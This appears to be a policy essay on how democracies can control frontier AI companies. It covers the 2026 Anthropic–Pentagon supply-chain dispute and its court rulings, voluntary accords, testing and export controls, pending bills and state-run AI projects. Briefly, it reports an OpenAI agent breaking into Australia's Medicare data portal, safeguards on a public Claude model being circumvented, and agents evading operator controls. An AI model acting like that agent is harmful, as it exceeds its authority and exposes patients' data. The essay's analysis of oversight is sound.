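American railroads also combined huge investment with political influence. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* compares the $670 billion that four technology companies planned to spend on AI in 2026, or 2.1 per cent of US GDP, with the 2 per cent spent on building railroads in the 1850s. The railroads' political power grew in the following decades, the Gilded Age. The journalist Derek Thompson, who interviewed the historian Richard White, credits them with creating the modern lobbying industry. The Nation's *Trains in Vain* summarises White's view that the transcontinental lines rewarded incompetence and corruption.

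Access to officials is a closer parallel than the spending figures. The New Republic cites a Bloomberg report that senior White House officials make their first outside call to Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm when considering measures that could affect technology companies' AI plans. Voters have no way to listen to these calls, although they can look up many campaign donations.

Voters eventually gained control over the railroads. In the 1870s, farmers who needed trains to sell their crops organised and won state laws limiting what railroads could charge. The Supreme Court upheld these laws in 1877, but in 1886 it stopped states from regulating journeys that crossed their borders. Congress responded the next year by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission. In 1897 the Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates, and Congress granted that power only in 1906, with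 the Hepburn Act.

Ordinary laws were enough to regulate the railroads, but they took about thirty years. During that time the railroads could not move their tracks abroad, and they still needed farmers' freight and workers who could strike. AI companies today also need customers, staff and land. But a thirty-year delay would be more dangerous with AI, because by then the companies and the government might no longer need the people demanding reform.

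## What has happened when governments and AI companies clashed?

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing its contract terms but could not make the company accept them. One court struck down most of the punishment, and another upheld the rest. In two other cases that year, governments depended on companies for information, first about a model that could find security flaws and then about an AI agent that had broken into a public health portal.

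### Anthropic's two conditions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses a target and fires without a human decision. The fullest account of what followed is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin that rests largely on undisputed facts.

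In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fire weapons on its own. He also said AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law gave Americans too little protection.

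In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause leaves only Congress and the courts to limit what the military does with AI, but Anthropic wanted to add its own limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, though he accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

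### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and has repeatedly renewed it. The Act lets the president order companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and to fill them before other customers' orders. General Groves had obtained a similar priority for the atomic bomb project in 1942. The Act also lets the government direct scarce materials to particular uses and pay firms to expand production.

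Presidents have mostly used these powers for physical goods, from steel in the 1950s to ventilators in 2020. It is much less clear whether a president could force a software company to drop its conditions of use or retrain a model that refuses certain tasks. Hegseth could still use the Korean War-era law as a threat, but the Pentagon never tested the question because it carried out its other threat.

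### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might allow someone to spy on or disrupt Pentagon systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that define the risk differently.

| | Law of 2010 (section 3252) | Law of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
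| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

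On 27 February the government went well beyond both laws. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this last order.

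Some agencies stopped using Claude that day, and others followed within a week. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Over a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it.

Unlike DuPont at Hanford, Anthropic owned its product, and the Pentagon had accepted its two conditions for about two years. But the Pentagon could buy from other companies, so one company's refusal could not by itself keep AI out of the uses it objected to. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater".

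### The ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means.

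On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim without a trial. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Undersecretary Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before the dispute became public, the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months, given it a top secret clearance and recorded no supply chain concern.

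Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, and that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. Hegseth also skipped safeguards. The law required him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but his letters to them did not discuss any. Pentagon rules required the undersecretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

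Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what the military asks the model to do. The government dropped the claim and argued that Anthropic might instead tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it.

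### Essential and a threat

Lin saw a contradiction in the government's position. At the same meeting, Hegseth had threatened both to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, and to impose the designation, which meant that it was a danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin concluded that these events were inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its software.

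A government can distrust a supplier it needs. Dependence makes an unreliable supplier more dangerous, which was roughly Michael's public complaint in March. The contradiction therefore mainly weakens the charge of possible sabotage, since it would make little sense to force a suspected saboteur to supply the armed forces. It does less to weaken the milder charge that Claude might refuse a task the military needed done.

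A week after the ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Lin had ruled only on the 2010 law, so the designation under the 2018 law still stood.

### The ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend that second designation while it considered the case, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

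At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas was more concerned about future models, because he expected AI to be "totally different" within three months. If he is right, the Pentagon can't learn much about the next model by testing the current one, although it could test the next one too.

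Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed.

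The decision depended on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, even if the developer has no bad motive. Henderson thought the law required malice (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026) and wrote that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

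The evidence that Claude was unreliable is fairly weak. One set of refusals occurred when a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped the agency fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Still, tests cannot cover every situation in a war, and judges usually hesitate to overrule the military about such risks.

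The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The majority, in passages that Reason quotes, noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon still gave the company a contract in 2025 and acted against it only when the talks failed. Lin stressed that the government acted the day after Amodei's public statement. That statement both criticized the government and finally refused the contract term, so the timing fits either retaliation for speech or a response to the failed talks. Michael's memo and the breadth of the orders are better evidence of retaliation, though the breadth matters less in the D.C. Circuit's case, which concerned only the Pentagon's own supply chain.

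### What remains in force

The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The injunction against the wider measures also stands, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. War on the Rocks' statement that courts had found the designation unlawful is therefore true only of the designation under the 2010 law. The government needed to win only one of the two cases to create serious problems for Anthropic's customers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out.

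On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied in November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse relies on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

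The decision could affect other developers if it stands. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain* suggests that the government could use the 2018 law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons, so the Pentagon would then have wide discretion over which developers to exclude.

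### A private veto or a punishment for criticism?

Supporters of the Pentagon see Anthropic as trying to limit an elected government's armed forces. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting lends this argument some support. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Under that arrangement, unelected executives would have decided in an emergency whether the military could proceed. Lin noted that Anthropic offered this as a way to relax the bans, and she found no evidence that it wanted any other role in operations.

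Anthropic's supporters see a government punishing a critic. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. If officials can use national security powers to punish critics, other companies have good reason to keep quiet about how the military uses AI, and voters would lose a source of information that is hard to replace.

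The two readings apply to different decisions. The Pentagon was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, as Lin accepted, so elected officials could control the military's choice of supplier without any designation. The punishment reading fits the later orders much better, because they covered agencies with no military role and companies' private business.

Neither side's terms left the decision to legislators. Congress could write Anthropic's two bans into law or decide that existing law is enough, and voters could hold its members responsible for that choice. The courts could not make the choice for Congress, but they reversed some of the government's measures and made Michael's memo and private emails public.

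### Who could use Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit first ruled against it, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The project gave selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software. According to a Northern District of California ruling, which relied on evidence from Anthropic's head of public sector, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company had access. It later gave access to government partners. News reports cited in the ruling said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Trump had told every agency in February to stop using Anthropic's products, but Lin's injunction had blocked that order.

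Here the company held the stronger position. It was the first to know what the model could do, it decided who would have access, and no federal law required official approval for the release. In the contract dispute, the government could use its size as a customer against Anthropic, but here it had to ask for access to a model it could not get elsewhere at the time.

Restricting access was reasonable, since attackers could use the model's ability to find flaws to break into systems. But the choice of users also determined which organisations could find and repair their own flaws first. The courts had no part in that choice, and Lin considered the model only as evidence about the government's motives.

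### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

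Anthropic had at least briefed American officials before it released Mythos Preview. Australia had legal authority over its portal, but for about three months officials could not use that authority to investigate this breach, warn patients or seek a court order. The same delay after a more harmful breach could have left patients exposed throughout. Judges cannot review an incident that nobody has reported, whereas they could review Hegseth's orders against Anthropic within weeks because he had posted them on social media.

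## What have democratic governments done so far?

Democratic governments have mostly relied on promises and cooperation from AI companies. By early December 2026, the US Congress had passed no law regulating frontier developers, but the Trump administration had made Anthropic suspend two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. The administration kept its rules for reviewing models secret. The European Union has a binding law, but its members depend heavily on American models and chips.

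### Control without ownership

Soft nationalisation is growing state control over companies through contracts, equity stakes, licences and security rules, without full ownership. Officials can add these measures one at a time, and each may look like ordinary regulation or purchasing. Buying a leading developer outright would be extremely expensive. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026 (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

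Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that the nationalisation of AI has already begun in this sense, citing subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases as signs of it. That definition is very broad. IBM relied heavily on Air Force contracts in the 1950s, yet it later thrived without them. One such measure is therefore weak evidence of nationalisation, and the term fits better when several are present.

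The measures below are ordered roughly from least to most state control. Public compute comes last because the state owns or directs the machines itself.

### Promises

In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading AI companies. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep the commitments, and only some said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

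Trump's own version is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for all AI.) Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

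1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including any risk that it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

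Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the Accord adds only that turning the measures into law may make sense later. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies also "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

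The Accord does little for democratic control. Auditors and directors will learn more about the models, but the company hires the auditor, and the findings don't go to Congress or the public under any of the four layers. Executives decide how to respond and could abandon the Accord without anyone's permission.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings may raise competition concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Amodei had this legal risk in mind when he asked for an exemption.

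On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter includes considering whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. Such a requirement would significantly change who learns of these incidents. But the Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and a day after the announcement El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found no role for it in enforcing the Accord. Its leaders include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, so companies may hesitate to be frank with it.

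Other governments have asked for promises too. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Prompt alerts could have spared Australia most of its three-month wait to learn about the Medicare breach, but a company could still choose to stay silent.

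### Disclosure

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the recent state laws require safety plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. In October 2026 California also created a process for validating AI auditors, which could help with a weakness of the Accord, that a company might choose a lenient auditor.

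These laws do better on all three questions. Developers must disclose information, although California's summaries of internal risks still go only to officials. Elected legislators wrote the rules and can change them, and Congress could override them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July version of one federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have replaced all three states' frontier laws with federal rules.

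Three U.S. federal agencies have published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that all ten practices are voluntary.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the broadest binding law. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall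 a model, so it can block models as well as obtain information about them. Companies can challenge the Commission's fines in court, and the European Parliament and national governments can amend the Act. A developer can also decline to sell a model in Europe, which would leave Europeans without the model and with little influence over it.

### Testing before release

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review of new models in the United States. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those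 partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry figures, including the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review will miss risks if developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The test also measures only hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help make biological weapons might not be covered.

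The Commerce Department has a small centre for testing AI, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report, says that the centre stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and that members of Congress asked why in August. Two former officials said that a White House office had since asked the centre to report to it informally. Closer ties could bring the centre more money and attention, but they could also let political staff change or suppress its findings, and voters would have no published results to compare with official statements.

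Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded, but it also depends on developers' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked both companies not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). British voters can hold ministers responsible for how the institute works, but American companies and officials decide which models it can test.

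### Blocking a release

Ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched off both models for its customers, as Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

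The controls lasted 18 days. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls them the first major use of American export law against AI models rather than chips. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

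While the controls were in force, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration approved a broad release in July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government now approves releases without clear authority from Congress. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. No evidence suggests this has happened, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company that has watched a rival lose two models will find it hard to treat the next request as optional. This is soft nationalisation in practice, because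 the government gained influence over future releases without buying a stake in the companies.

The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews in August but had not published it by 13 October. On that date, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could learn from a published hacking test and developers could train their models to get around it. But those reasons do not apply to basic procedure, such as which official decides, how long the decision may take and how a company can appeal.

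Members of Congress have had to ask for this information by letter. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department to state its legal authority and criteria (Representative Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators asked which agencies and officials make such decisions (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Albert Engel was in a similar position when he questioned the War Department about the Manhattan Project in 1945, although today's legislators know what the programme is for and can complain about it in public.

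The June controls also do poorly on the other two questions. The Commerce Department decided alone, and Anthropic got the decision reversed by making promises to the same officials.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give this power a legal basis. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below mostly follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's grounds for blocking a model come from the July version, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes it. The sponsor has since revised the bill.

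| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who could block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The federal government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
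| On what grounds | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The developer has no approval to release it | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Not the main tool, which is a licence | Yes |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the government approved it, so an administration could hurt a company it disliked by delaying approval. The FRONTIER Act would let a release go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary stepped in, so a slow or understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through.

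A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, is meant to avoid both problems. It would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency, which would have 30 days to review them and could take 30 more. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

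The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills that deals directly with the pace of development. It would let regulators limit how fast a company's models improve, or require people to supervise AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated research. The bill would also cover the stronger models that companies keep for internal use. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. The length of task that AI can complete would grow about 35-fold in those 18 months if it kept doubling every 3.5 months, as METR measured among models from 2025.

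Any of these bills would improve on the present arrangement. Voters would know who was responsible for blocking a model, judges would have a specific law to apply, and Congress could amend it. The Center for American Progress proposes going further by letting Congress override individual decisions. Under the bills, officials who answer to the president would still make day-to-day decisions, which is a reason to want published decisions and a quick right of appeal. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so those laws would still offer protection if the federal regulator were weak.

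None of these bills is law. Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has a Republican backer, though a Republican also co-sponsors the American AI Security Act. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

### A public share in AI companies

OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, and has separately proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of AI's profits. The government already owns part of the chip maker Intel. Kalash supports small stakes, arguing that the public should share in AI companies' profits because the companies benefit from public research, contracts and energy. The companies might offer a stake partly because it could make them more popular.

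The money would matter less than the headline suggests. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 per person in the United States. A stake that size also would not let the government outvote other shareholders.

The main objection to a public stake in OpenAI is that the government would profit from a company it regulates. If a new safety rule halved OpenAI's value, the government would lose $35 billion on paper. Kalash warns that companies could use a public stake to buy lenient treatment. One reply is that the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because federal corporation tax takes 21 per cent of taxable profits. But that tax also applies to OpenAI's competitors, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Anthropic or a new company.

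Kalash proposes putting the shares in a separate fund with little or no voting power, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and ruling out any exemption from competition, liability or safety law. This would keep the fund's managers away from the regulators, but a president or legislature could still want the fund to grow, especially if citizens came to expect a yearly payment from it. Owning the same small percentage of every large developer would at least remove the reason to favor one of them.

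Democratic control would depend on how a government acquired the stake. A public vote on published terms would let citizens learn about the deal and object to it. The public learned of the talks with OpenAI from press reports. A later government might also find it hard to sell shares that paid for popular programmes.

### Public compute and the fear of dependence

A government can also build or fund its own compute. The best-known American programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and use them to train AI for research. Some of those laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as part of the Manhattan Project.

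The Genesis Mission is not a Manhattan-style project, although the comparison fits its laboratories better than its structure. General Groves controlled the only American plants that could make a bomb. The Genesis Mission leaves frontier developers in charge of their models, staff and data centres, and the leading private machines are far more powerful than the government's. It is also much easier to control democratically than the Manhattan Project was, because its purpose is public, Congress can refuse to fund it and a later president can cancel it.

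Through its IndiaAI Mission, India gives its own AI companies funding and access to public compute. Kalash reports that the government may receive a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. This would be a clearer bargain than the one OpenAI has discussed, since the public would get shares for something it had supplied. The conflict of interest would remain, and it could be worse if the government also decided which companies received chips.

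Allies of the United States have another reason to want their own compute. The export controls of June 2026 cut off foreign users of two of the best models at once, including users in friendly countries. The request to withhold models from Britain's institute followed three months later. Both decisions were temporary, but foreign voters and legislators had no part in making or reversing them. In 1946, Congress similarly barred Britain from the atomic research it had helped to start. A country whose hospitals, banks and army relied on an American model would have much more to lose from a cutoff than British scientists did in 1946.

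The European Union plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). That is less than a fifth of what five American companies spent on property and equipment in one quarter. The centres could still run good open-weight models for public services, and no foreign company could switch those models off. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies design most advanced AI chips, so the US government could restrict the supply of new chips.

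## Would a state-run AI project protect democracy?

A state-run AI project would put the strongest models under officials whom voters can remove, but it might also give those officials the means to stay in power. Its effect on democracy would depend on the safeguards Congress wrote into law before the project succeeded. Such a project would add less now than it would have in 2024, because private spending on AI has since matched spending on the Apollo programme.

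### Who wants a state project, and why

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, describes how it might start. Frightening demonstrations of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies, would alarm Washington as Covid did in early 2020, when Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks. The companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This would be a Manhattan-style project, meaning a single AI programme that a government starts and directs and that pools private compute and staff.

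Aschenbrenner thinks it would be reckless to let a chief executive command superintelligence, which he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence. He also doubts that any company could protect its models from a determined Chinese intelligence service, or that competing companies would slow down when safety required it. He presents a state-run project mainly as a forecast and admits that the government might run it badly.

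The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the report. They proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of other customers' orders. Both measures address speed rather than oversight. A year later, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the commission instead prioritised a new federal body for economic statecraft.

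Harris and Harris (2025) focus mainly on security in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the company Gladstone AI. They interviewed over 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. A special forces operator told them that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key part of a large data centre. The security chief of a $2 billion data centre thought repairs would take at least six months. Most of the sources are anonymous and the published text has many redactions, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

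Harris and Harris suggest that the Department of Energy supervise a partnership with the AI companies, and do not insist on state ownership. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run such fast-moving research from day to day. Under their proposal, investors would keep paying for more capable models in return for a share of the profits, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI.

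The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalise the AI companies for democratic reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he complains that the public cannot see inside the companies and so cannot tell whether they are building something deadly or exaggerating to attract investors. He also objects to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls nationalisation a question of sovereignty and says the owners should get nothing.

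Others on the left are more cautious. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) supports public ownership but warns that elites could keep control of a nationalised industry. The US nuclear arsenal supports this warning because the president alone can order its use, even though the public owns it.

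Even Sam Altman has said it "might be better" if AGI were a government project, though he thought this was unlikely to happen, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

### How much compute could a state project use?

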